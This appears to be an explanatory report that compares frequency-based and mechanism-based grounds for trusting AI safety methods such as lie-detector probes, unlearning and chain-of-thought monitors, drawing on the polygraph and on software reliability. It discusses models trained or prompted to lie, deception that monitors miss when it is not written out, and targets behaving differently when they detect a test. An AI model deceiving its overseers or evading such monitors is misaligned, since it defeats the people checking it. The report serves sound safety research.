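# Sound-mechanism and hit-rate models of why an AI safety method works

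## Two meanings of "this safety method works"

A safety method is a procedure for detecting, removing or ruling out dangerous properties of an AI system. Examples include lie detectors that read a language model's internal state, unlearning (further training meant to strip a model of particular knowledge), and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Nobody can test a method on every case that will matter, so trust in it has to rest on a record of having been right, an explanation of why it should be right, or both.

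A method can have a high hit rate without a sound mechanism, as a hypothetical detector shows. The detector reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an output, and reports whether the model is asserting something that it represents as false. Its developers test it on statements they already know to be honest or false. It is right on the first 50, but on the 51st the model asserts a falsehood and the detector classifies it as honest. The developers find that rewording the statement without changing its content flips the reading, while putting a true claim into the same wording leaves the reading unchanged. The detector had been responding to wording, which gave the right answer in the first 50 cases because the false statements happened to share a style that the honest ones lacked.

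After the failure, one developer could point out that the detector has been right 50 times in 51, or about 98% of the time, and keep using it. A colleague could answer that it was never detecting falsehood, and stop using it. Both statements are true, because the first is about how often the output was correct and the second is about what the output depends on. The difference matters for predicting the 52nd case. If that case comes from the same source as the first 50, wording will probably give the right answer again. If it comes from a model that lies in the style of its honest statements, the earlier successes are no reason to expect another.

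A verdict is one case in which a safety method can be scored right or wrong. The hit rate is the proportion of correct verdicts over a stated population of cases, so 50 in 51 correct in a sample estimates the hit rate only for the kind of case that the developers sampled. The rationale is the stated account of why a method's verdicts should be correct. The detector's rationale is that activations carry a representation of falsehood and that the detector reads it. A method is sound when its rationale is true within its stated scope. A hit rate can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas a method is either sound or not. The detector in the example has a high proportion of correct verdicts but a false rationale.

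The hit-rate model treats a method's reliability as an unknown frequency of correct verdicts, while the sound-mechanism model treats it as the hypothesis that the method's rationale is correct. Both names are this report's own, not established terms.

### The same fault in real detectors

Real lie detectors have failed in much the same way. Many of them are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on questions that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one set, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and breaks the instruction, while a false answer, 11, appears in square brackets and obeys it. A probe that tracks truth should rate the first answer higher, whereas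 one that tracks obedience should rate the second higher. Another set uses worked examples that reward wrong answers, so that a false answer becomes the likelier continuation. In the third, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to the probes' training data, in which truth, obedience and likelihood had gone together. Their new probe, trained on data that breaks up some of these pairings, passed all three tests. This suggests that the problem lay more in the old training data than in probing itself, although passing three tests rules out only three stand-ins for truth.

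A longer record would not have exposed the fault earlier if the added cases were of the same kind. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a small game. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. On every ally trial, the true bit is the same as the answer the task calls for. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore gets identical training data whichever of the two it is supposed to measure, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

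In one comparison, the study tested two probes on a version of the model Llama-3.1-8B instructed to deceive rivals. The first probe was fitted to one particular prompt, and the second was carried over from a reference prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally trial. On the same set of rival trials, the first scored 0.080 on AUROC and the second scored 0.986. AUROC measures how well a score ranks one kind of case above another, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. The game is artificial, with one-character answers and a prompt that states the bit outright, so the numbers may not carry over to realistic lies. The argument about labels does not depend on the game. If two properties agree on every scored case, adding more such cases cannot show which property a detector measures.

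Researchers sometimes acknowledge that their own tools may perform well without measuring what they are meant to measure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes that generalize well to other datasets, but lists as a limitation that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

An unsound detector can still be useful. Levinstein and Herrmann trained truth probes on positive sentences and found that the probes did badly on negated versions of the same sentences. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlates with truth on the training sets. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that a successful probe at least shows that the activations carry information correlated with truth, and that not every correlation is spurious.

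*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it may be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying itself. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95%. The weak hope needs only a decent hit rate on the cases that auditors will meet. The strong hope requires claims about beliefs, which a detector of something else could support only as long as what it detects stays correlated with belief.

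Their results suggest that it may not do so for long. Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. For the three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest statements, where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. Cooney and colleagues judge the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak hope still plausible.

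### What counts as a verdict

Scoring a detector requires knowing the right answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers mostly lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Deception has to be something like a known falsehood, where the model states the opposite of what it believes, because a model that says something false may simply be mistaken. But it is hard to establish what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of the claim. They think the prompt had changed what the model believed. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a detector would have been right not to flag it.

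Researchers also disagree about which statements to label as lies. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the standards of evidence in research on misaligned AI, tested two published deception probes on falsehoods that they regard as harmless: sarcasm, an actor's lines, translations of somebody else's lie, and the beliefs of a medieval peasant whom the model is playing. They label all of these honest, and the probes often raised false alarms. But von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie anything that contradicts what the model would assert as a default assistant, and their test set includes a medieval physician as one of its characters. A probe that fired on both the peasant and the physician would be wrong by the first rule and right by the second. The rules differ partly because the first team wants to find an intent to deceive and the second wants to find falsehoods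 that could mislead a user, but any hit rate still depends on which rule is used.

For unlearning, a verdict is one test of whether the removed knowledge reappears, for instance when a tester rephrases a question or trains the model a little further, because the method produces no reading to compare with a label. The method is right on a test if the knowledge does not reappear. One model can therefore yield many verdicts. The rationale is that the training deleted the knowledge and did not just suppress its expression, and this bears on all of them.

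For a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the method is a monitor (often a second language model) that reads the trace and reports whether some behaviour is present. Each trace with a known answer gives one verdict. The usual rationale is that traces are faithful, meaning they reflect the computation that produced the answer. Scoring is difficult because researchers often take their labels from traces too. Smith and colleagues point out that any deception the model does not write down is then labelled "benign", so nobody can tell whether a monitor detects deception in general or only deception that is written out. Cooney and colleagues met a version of this problem. A judge that read the chain of thought did best on their models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but they attribute part of its success to their procedure for verifying beliefs, which favoured models whose hidden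 beliefs were legible in the chain of thought.

### Safety cases

A safety case can use both kinds of ground. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A safety case commonly consists of a claim (such as "this model cannot carry out that attack"), evidence (such as test results), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Test results show what a system did under the test conditions, and how far they apply to later use depends on how well those conditions represent it. Evidence about mechanism can apply more widely because it gives a reason to expect the same behaviour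 elsewhere. But the account of the mechanism may be wrong, and testing is one of the main ways to find that out, so a safety case that omits either kind of evidence has a gap.

Engineers in older industries rely heavily on evidence from design. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineering decisions reduced the chance of harm throughout its development, not because test planes failed to crash, though testing is one step in the argument. They complain that safety cases for AI tend to argue from the developer's failure to find problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies, of which about forty explicitly use empirical evidence and only six explicitly use mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues hold that no single mode of reasoning suffices for AI. Gupta and colleagues similarly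 distinguish evidence that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate in a certain set-up from evidence of why it occurs, and they reserve the second for safety cases that must stay reliable when conditions change. They are discussing claims about models, but the distinction also applies to claims about methods.

### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

To compare the two models exactly takes a little probability. A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a new piece of evidence. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' rule in odds form connects them:

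posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence has come in.

Suppose a householder thinks there is a 10% chance that a buried water pipe is leaking, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A damp patch then appears on the lawn. The probability of such a patch is 0.8 if the pipe is leaking and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9 and the probability of a leak rises to 8/17, or about 47%.

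The figure of 0.1 is an average over two cases in which there is no leak. After heavy rain, a damp patch on the lawn has a probability of, say, 0.5, and in dry weather it has a probability of 0.02. If the householder gives heavy rain a weight of one sixth, the average is 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.02 × 5/6 = 0.1. Any rival hypothesis that combines several possibilities needs an average like this, and the result depends on the weights.

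Next the householder closes every tap and watches the water meter overnight, and it does not move. The probability of this is 0.02 if the pipe leaks and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.021. The odds of a leak drop from 8 to 9 to about 0.019, and the probability to just under 2%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the pipe leaks, the damp patch gives no further information about the meter.) This one observation outweighs the damp patch and the prior together because it was very improbable if the pipe leaks and close to certain if it doesn't.

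Evidence that is improbable under one hypothesis changes the odds only if its probability under the other is different. If the two probabilities are equal, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however much of that evidence accumulates. The ally trials in Jayabahu's game are an example, because a probe that follows the true bit and a probe that follows the prescribed answer would both get every trial right.

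## Reliability as a frequency of correct verdicts

The hit-rate model has one unknown, p, the probability that a safety method's next verdict is correct. It assumes that p is the same for every case and that, given p, whether one verdict is correct is independent of whether the next one is. Learning how far to trust the method is then like estimating a coin's bias from repeated flips.

Because nobody knows p, the model spreads probability over all its possible values from 0 to 1. The usual tool for this is the beta distribution, a family of curves set by two positive numbers, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to

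p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean, a/(a + b), is the probability that the next verdict will be correct. If a and b both equal 1, the curve is flat. This uniform prior treats every hit rate as equally likely before any verdicts come in.

To update, the observer only needs to count the correct and wrong verdicts. For a given p, the probability of a particular series of s correct verdicts and f wrong ones is p^s × (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, and the result is another beta distribution, with s added to a and f added to b. In effect, a and b are counts of correct and wrong verdicts from before the test.

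### The rule of succession

Suppose an observer starts from the uniform prior and sees n correct verdicts in a row. The curve for p is then proportional to p^n. The probability that the next verdict is also correct is the average of p over this curve, which is the integral of p^(n + 1) divided by the integral of p^n. Between 0 and 1 these integrals equal 1/(n + 2) and 1/(n + 1), so the probability is

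(n + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates a method's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) after s correct verdicts and f wrong ones.

For the hypothetical detector that followed wording, the expected hit rate after 50 successes is 51/52, or 0.981. After the failure on the 51st case, it falls to 51/53, or 0.962. Another 51 correct verdicts in a row would bring it back to 0.981.

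The failure lowers the forecast for a long run of verdicts more than the forecast for the next one. The chance that the next m verdicts will all be correct is the average of p^m, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) after n straight successes. After 50 successes, the chance that the next 100 verdicts will all be correct is therefore 51/151, or 0.34. After the failure, it is (51 × 52)/(151 × 152), or about 0.12. Someone who needs only one more verdict has little reason to change plans, but the chance of getting a hundred correct in a row has fallen by about two-thirds.

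The calculation does not include the cause of the failure. Whether the developers discover that a corrupted file scrambled the activations on that one case or that the detector responds to wording, f rises by one and the expected hit rate is 0.962.

A defender of the hit-rate model could reply that the developers should now keep two counts, one for cases where a statement's wording reflects whether it is honest and another for cases where it doesn't. The second count would contain a single failure, which gives an expected hit rate of 1/3 from a uniform prior. This is a much better forecast for a model that lies in the style of its honest statements. But the developers could separate the two groups only after learning what the detector responds to. Any 51 cases can be divided in many ways, and the tally of right and wrong verdicts does not show which division is useful.

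### When nobody knows the right answers

When verdicts can be checked, an observer can judge a source by how often it turns out to be right. Researchers who study testimony call this outcome-based updating. A pregnancy test can be judged this way because within months everyone knows whether it was right. When nobody can check the verdicts, an observer can still judge a source by how well its reports agree with what the observer already believes, which is called expectation-based updating.

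The philosopher Erik Olsson published a hit-rate model in 2011 and used it to simulate groups of people who learn from one another. A source reports on a claim that is either true or false, and its reliability, r, is the probability that it reports correctly. The observer keeps a probability distribution over r, which ranges from 0 (every report is false) through 0.5 (reports are unrelated to the truth) to 1 (every report is true). A competing model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann allows only perfect sources and random ones. The bottom of Olsson's scale is useful for describing detectors, because one probe ranked truth and falsehood almost exactly the wrong way round on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game.

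Each report changes two beliefs at once. Let h be the probability that the observer gave the claim before the source asserted it, and let M be the mean of the distribution over r. The new probability of the claim is

hM / (hM + (1 − h)(1 − M)).

The observer also updates the distribution over r by multiplying its height at each value of r by hr + (1 − h)(1 − r), the probability that a source with that reliability would have made this report. The observer then rescales the distribution so that it sums to 1.

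Suppose an auditor's prior for a detector's reliability is a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 1, which has a mean of 0.667. The detector then flags a statement that the auditor had thought only 10% likely to be deceptive. The auditor's probability of deception rises to 18%, while their trust in the detector falls to 0.545. A colleague who had thought deception 90% likely ends at 95%, and their trust in the detector rises to 0.737. An observer who began at 50% ends at 67% and learns nothing about the detector's reliability.

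If the auditor could find out the truth, the ordinary count would apply, and trust would go to 0.75 if the flag was right or 0.5 if it was wrong. The 0.545 is an average of these two values, with weights of 18% and 82%. Expectation-based updating fills in the missing answer with the observer's own opinion. As a result, a detector loses credit when it correctly exposes a model everybody thought honest and gains credit when it repeats a common mistake, which is a serious drawback in a tool meant to correct misplaced trust.

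Deception researchers can use outcome-based counting on models that they have told or trained to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did. For models that might deceive without being told or trained to, researchers lack the confident labels that counting needs, as Smith and colleagues complain, and can only use expectation-based updating. Applying a hit rate from the first kind of case to the second requires an argument that the two are alike. The large drop that Cooney and colleagues found between prompted and trained liars is a reason to ask for that argument.

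### What the count assumes

Fifty verdicts are fifty pieces of evidence only if the cases are independent. In the detector example they were not, because a detector that responded only to the shared style would get all the false statements right if it got the first one right. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a milder form of this problem in red-team evaluations, which are tests that try to provoke a model into harmful output. Test-writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to treat them alike. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

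The hit-rate model also assumes that verdicts are scored against correct labels. Random errors in the labels pull a measured hit rate towards one half. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95% and a detector with a true hit rate of 90% scores 86%. Label errors that agree with the detector's output are more dangerous because they raise its score. This can happen when the labels come from the same reasoning traces that a monitor reads.

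Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur cites the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures.

The last assumption is that the test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the method. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity measure, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. If harmful behaviour is confined to a kind of request that is very rare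 in the test and very common in use, a clean test result puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

### How low a failure rate testing can establish

Even when all these assumptions hold, a clean record supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software whose failure could kill people. They applied the rule of succession to a development method that had always produced good enough software. After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product is not good enough is still 1 in 12. They thought the assumptions behind even this figure were probably optimistic, since a new project may differ from the old ones in ways nobody knows how to measure.

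They also considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that the program will run for a further t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. Nearly the same rule applies to the detector: after 50 successes, the chance of 50 more is 51/101. Civil aircraft must meet a standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer with no other knowledge would need to have already watched a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, to put the chance of another billion at one half.

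An observer can start from a more favourable prior, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, but who can test it for only a thousand. Under one prior that would permit this conclusion, the observer gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and a thousand hours without failure raise that to 50%. The observer must have some ground for the 45.8%, such as knowledge of how the engineers designed the system or an argument for the probability that it contains no relevant fault (the "probability of perfection").

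Repairing a method after a failure does not simply restore its record, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70.

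Kaur's figures for red-team evaluations follow the same pattern. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. At any higher rate, the probability of a clean result would have been below 5%. The same formula gives an upper bound on a detector's error rate. If all 50 of its verdicts are correct, that bound is 5.8%.

| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no harm | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
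|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such suites can rule out common failures but are far too small to rule out rare ones, including the catastrophes that a safety case may most need to exclude. Kaur assumed the harm rates in the table rather than measuring them, so the table shows how a test of a given size would perform, but not how often any real model causes harm.

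Improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe model 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of 9. If the unsafe model caused harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one half as often, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. However, to know that a campaign is this good, testers need a reference model that definitely has the dangerous capability. Even then, they would overestimate the campaign if the target behaves differently when it detects a test.

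Kaur also compares a clean record with a single failure, and shows how little one failure can matter when both hypotheses are frequencies. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Finding one still favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would be expected to produce about five. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output favours the higher rate, but only by 1.5 to 1. When one rate is twice the other, a single failure can never favour the higher rate by more than 2 to 1.

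The result changes if the question is whether a model can produce a certain output at all. One reproduced example then has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by the probability of a false alarm, or 100 if that probability is 1%. Kaur warns against comparing this number with the earlier ones, because they apply to different questions.

### The polygraph

The polygraph, a lie detector for people, records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. US agencies have used it to look for spies among their employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed whether the scientific evidence supported this use, particularly at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

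The committee drew on 57 studies, which the National Research Council lists as containing 3,681 examinations. Its accuracy index, equivalent to AUROC, had a median of 0.86 in 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 in seven field datasets, and the middle half of all the values lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The committee concluded that for people like those in the studies, without training in how to beat the test, the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

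The National Research Council nevertheless held that this accuracy did not carry over to employee screening. All the studies concerned specific incidents, typically a mock crime, so the examiner could ask about a particular act and the person knew whether the answer was true. Screening relies on general questions, such as whether somebody has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Two employees with the same minor lapse may understand such a question differently and react differently to it. The Council also found no clear agreement within any agency on what counted as a correct result. Some treated the test as a way to detect serious breaches, and others as a way to draw out admissions of any size.

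The committee thought that even the figures for specific incidents were too high. Field studies often relied on confessions to establish who had lied, and a failed test can lead to the interrogation that produces a confession. A liar who passes may never confess and so never enter the data. Government studies of a screening test had a similar bias. When examiners failed a truthful participant, they could look for another explanation of the reaction, and some of these participants were then dropped from the results. As the National Research Council pointed out, nobody made a comparable search among the liars the test had caught, so the procedure lowered the apparent rate of false alarms.

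Spies are very rare among employees. The National Research Council considered polygraph screening of a hypothetical 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 spies pass. The second setting gives the right answer for more than 99.5% of the people tested, but an examiner who passed everyone without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. A single hit rate hides this tradeoff because it counts a missed spy and a wrongly accused employee as equal errors.

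These objections would apply even if the polygraph rested on a sound account of how lying affects the body, because spies would be no more common and general questions no clearer. The committee's remaining objection did concern that account. It distinguished criterion validity, meaning measured accuracy, from construct validity, which requires a tested theory of how the results relate to what they are supposed to reveal. It argued that accuracy data show that a test works for people and situations like those in the studies. Researchers cannot easily run trials on real spies, who may also have learned countermeasures that no study has examined, so confidence that the test would work on them has to come from theory.

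The National Research Council committee judged the polygraph's theoretical rationale to be "quite weak". The test works as intended only if lying produces a distinctive psychological state, that state produces distinctive bodily responses, and the instrument and scoring detect those responses. Yet a truthful person who fears a false accusation can react much as a liar does. Polygraph specialists had proposed several theories of why liars respond more strongly to some questions, but the committee found no studies that tested these theories against one another.

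One comparison in the data suggests that a method based on a better theory does not necessarily have a better hit rate. Some polygraph tests are designed to detect whether a person recognizes details that only a culprit would know, and research on them has consistently drawn on an established theory of how people respond to significant stimuli. Their median accuracy was 0.88, against 0.85 for the more common format, and the difference was not statistically significant. These accuracy figures alone gave little reason to prefer either format under the tested conditions.

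In October 2006, the Department of Energy issued a rule that ended polygraph screening conducted without specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

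## Reliability as the hypothesis that the rationale is correct

The only unknown in the sound-mechanism model is also whether the method's rationale is true. Evidence can raise or lower an observer's probability that it is true, but a probability of 0.7 does not mean that the detector is 70% sound.

A rationale for trusting a method has to include the claims that a certain mechanism exists, that it operates in the cases at issue, and that it produces correct verdicts there. For a lie detector, these claims are that the model internally represents some of its own assertions as false, that the detector picks up this representation in the conversations auditors care about, and that a statement which triggers the detector there is a lie. Each claim can fail separately. The model might have no such representation. It might have one that the detector picks up in short factual answers but not in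 a long negotiation. Or the detector might pick it up in an actor's lines, which the model represents as false but which many researchers would not call lies.

A developer can make a rationale more likely to be true by narrowing its scope, but the rationale then covers fewer of the cases that matter. In the extreme, the developer claims only that the detector works on the 50 statements in the test set, which adds nothing to the record of 50 correct verdicts.

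### Soundness and accuracy

A rationale that is exactly true guarantees correct verdicts within its scope. A sound method can still have a poor record if testers score its verdicts against wrong labels or use it on cases outside its scope. The wording detector was unsound, yet it had a good record at first.

| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | An alarm that compares one sensor reading with a fixed limit, tested on readings with known answers | A detector that reads a model's beliefs correctly, scored by testers who count "I am Qwen" as a lie although the model believes it |
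| Unsound | The wording detector on its first 50 cases | The wording detector on a model that lies in the style of its honest statements |

The wording detector appears twice because a record depends on the cases as well as the method.

### Perfect sources and random ones

The simplest formal version of this view is the Bovens-Hartmann model, the competitor to Olsson's. A source reports that some claim is true, and the observer is unsure both about the claim and about the source. The model consists of four conditional probabilities:

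- P(report | claim true, source reliable) = 1
- P(report | claim false, source reliable) = 0
- P(report | claim true, source unreliable) = a
- P(report | claim false, source unreliable) = a

A reliable source is therefore always right, while an unreliable one makes the report with probability a whether or not the claim is true. Usually a is set to 0.5. Random answers are a convenient way to model a source whose workings the observer knows nothing about, though real instruments don't answer at random.

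Let h be the observer's prior probability for the claim and q the prior probability that the source is reliable. After the report, Bayes' rule gives

P(claim) = h(q + a(1 − q)) / (hq + a(1 − q))

P(reliable) = hq / (hq + a(1 − q)).

Suppose an auditor gives a detector a one-third chance of being reliable and sets a at 0.5. The expected hit rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.667, the same as for the auditor who used Olsson's model. The detector then flags a statement that the auditor had thought 10% likely to be deceptive. The probability of deception rises to 18%, the probability that the detector is reliable falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected hit rate falls to 0.545. The 18% and the 0.545 match Olsson's model because the two priors have the same mean and variance, so after a single report it makes no difference whether the auditor treats reliability as a matter of degree or as all or nothing.

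The two models diverge once the auditor can check several verdicts. If the next ten cases have known answers and the detector gets them all right, an auditor who started with the beta prior expects a hit rate of 12/13, or 0.923. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, each correct verdict doubles the odds that the source is reliable, because a random source would have been right half the time. Ten of them turn odds of 1 to 2 into 512 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. (One checked error would turn it into zero.)

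This confidence is too easy to reach because the model's only alternative to a perfect source is a coin toss, and ten correct verdicts are more than enough to rule that out. They do not rule out the wording detector, which was right on its first 50 cases. The observer needs to consider more kinds of unsound source than this model includes.

The model also leaves out why a reliable source is right. A sound method is always right within its scope, but it could be right for a reason nobody has identified, and its stated rationale would then be false. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, do allow reasons for reliability to come from outside the model. They compare several ways of supporting a hypothesis with an instrument that is not fully reliable, and they treat theoretical support for the instrument's reliability as a different strategy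 from calibration. Calibration means checking the instrument against known answers, as the hit-rate model does. Theoretical support can raise q before the instrument has produced any readings.

### The probability of perfection

Software engineers have developed the all-or-nothing view furthest. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) contrast two ways to assess safety-critical programs. The "statistical" position uses realistic testing to estimate the failure rate, θ, the probability that the program fails on one execution. The "perfectionist" position uses reviews, proofs and good development practice to gain confidence that the program has no relevant defects. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, the people who approve life-critical software think as perfectionists. They see an extra verification step as raising the chance that the program is free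 of dangerous defects, not as lowering a bound on its failure rate.

A program is perfect if it executes correctly on every possible demand, and faulty otherwise. Bertolino and Strigini ask how likely it is to survive T executions without failing. It can do so by being perfect, in which case survival is certain, or by being faulty and lucky. Adding the two gives the survival equation:

P(survive T) = P(perfect) + (1 − P(perfect)) × P(no failure in T | faulty).

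If a faulty program fails independently on each execution with probability θ, the last term is (1 − θ)^T. The statistical approach generally assumes that P(perfect) is zero, which leaves only (1 − θ)^T. For any θ above zero, this shrinks towards zero as T grows. How quickly that matters depends on the application, as Bertolino and Strigini's examples show:

| Application | Executions over its lifetime | Survival if θ is 1 in a billion | Survival if θ is 1 in 10 million | Survival if θ is 1 in 100,000 |
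|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant protection system | 60 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.9994 |
| Flight-critical system in an airliner type | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.698 | about 0 |
| Critical system in a car model | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 |

The airliner figure assumes 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years. US aviation rules required that catastrophic equipment failures be "not anticipated to occur" during the whole operational life of an aircraft type. If that means a probability below 10%, a failure rate of one in ten million per flight is too high, because it gives about a 30% chance of at least one failure. The rate would have to be below about 3 in 100 million. Establishing this at 95% confidence would take roughly 100 million test flights without a failure, by the same formula that gave the bound for 520 red-team prompts.

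A justified 0.9 probability that the program is perfect would meet the requirement directly. A perfect program never fails, so the chance of a lifetime without failure would be at least 0.9 for 3.6 million flights or any other number. If a faulty program would fail once in ten million flights, the survival equation gives a chance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.698, or 0.970, for 3.6 million flights.

However, a probability of perfection doesn't indicate how unreliable the program is if it is faulty. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Space Shuttle's software, first delivered with a bug that would cause a synchronization error in more than 1 in 100 start-ups, and the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect, so they think testing is worthwhile even when it can't run long enough to demonstrate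 the required reliability.

The probability of perfection also helps explain why aviation standards require more checks on software whose failure would be worse, although nobody can say how much each check lowers the failure rate. The most critical software has to meet 71 objectives. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes that the checks raise confidence that the program has no faults, and that this lowers the overall probability of failure, which is the probability that the program is faulty multiplied by the probability that it fails if faulty. If the chance of a fault is 1 in 100 and a faulty program fails once in 1,000 demands, the overall probability of failure is 1 in 100,000 per demand. More recent work still distinguishes perfection from a very low failure rate. For example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian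 Inference Problems* (2025) includes an illustration that gives fault-freeness a probability of 0.9 and divides most of the rest among ranges of possible failure rates.

### A simple channel behind a complicated one

The distinction matters most when engineers combine two systems. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim it is perfect, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

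Multiplying the failure rates of two such channels would be wrong because their failures aren't independent. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure in one channel suggests that the demand was hard, which makes a failure in the other more likely. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids the problem by giving the simple channel a probability of imperfection instead of a failure rate.

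Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. The system cannot fail on a demand that A handles correctly, and it cannot fail at all if B is perfect. It can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. They then observe that B's imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

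P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on it) × P(B is imperfect).

Any particular program is either perfect or not, but Littlewood and Rushby suggest a way to give its perfection a probability. They suggest thinking of B's program as a random draw from all possible programs, where the problem and the development process determine how likely each one is to be drawn. The probability of imperfection is then the proportion of draws that would produce an imperfect program. So the sound-mechanism model can also use a frequency, namely how often a way of producing methods yields a sound one, whereas the hit-rate model uses how often one method yields a correct verdict.

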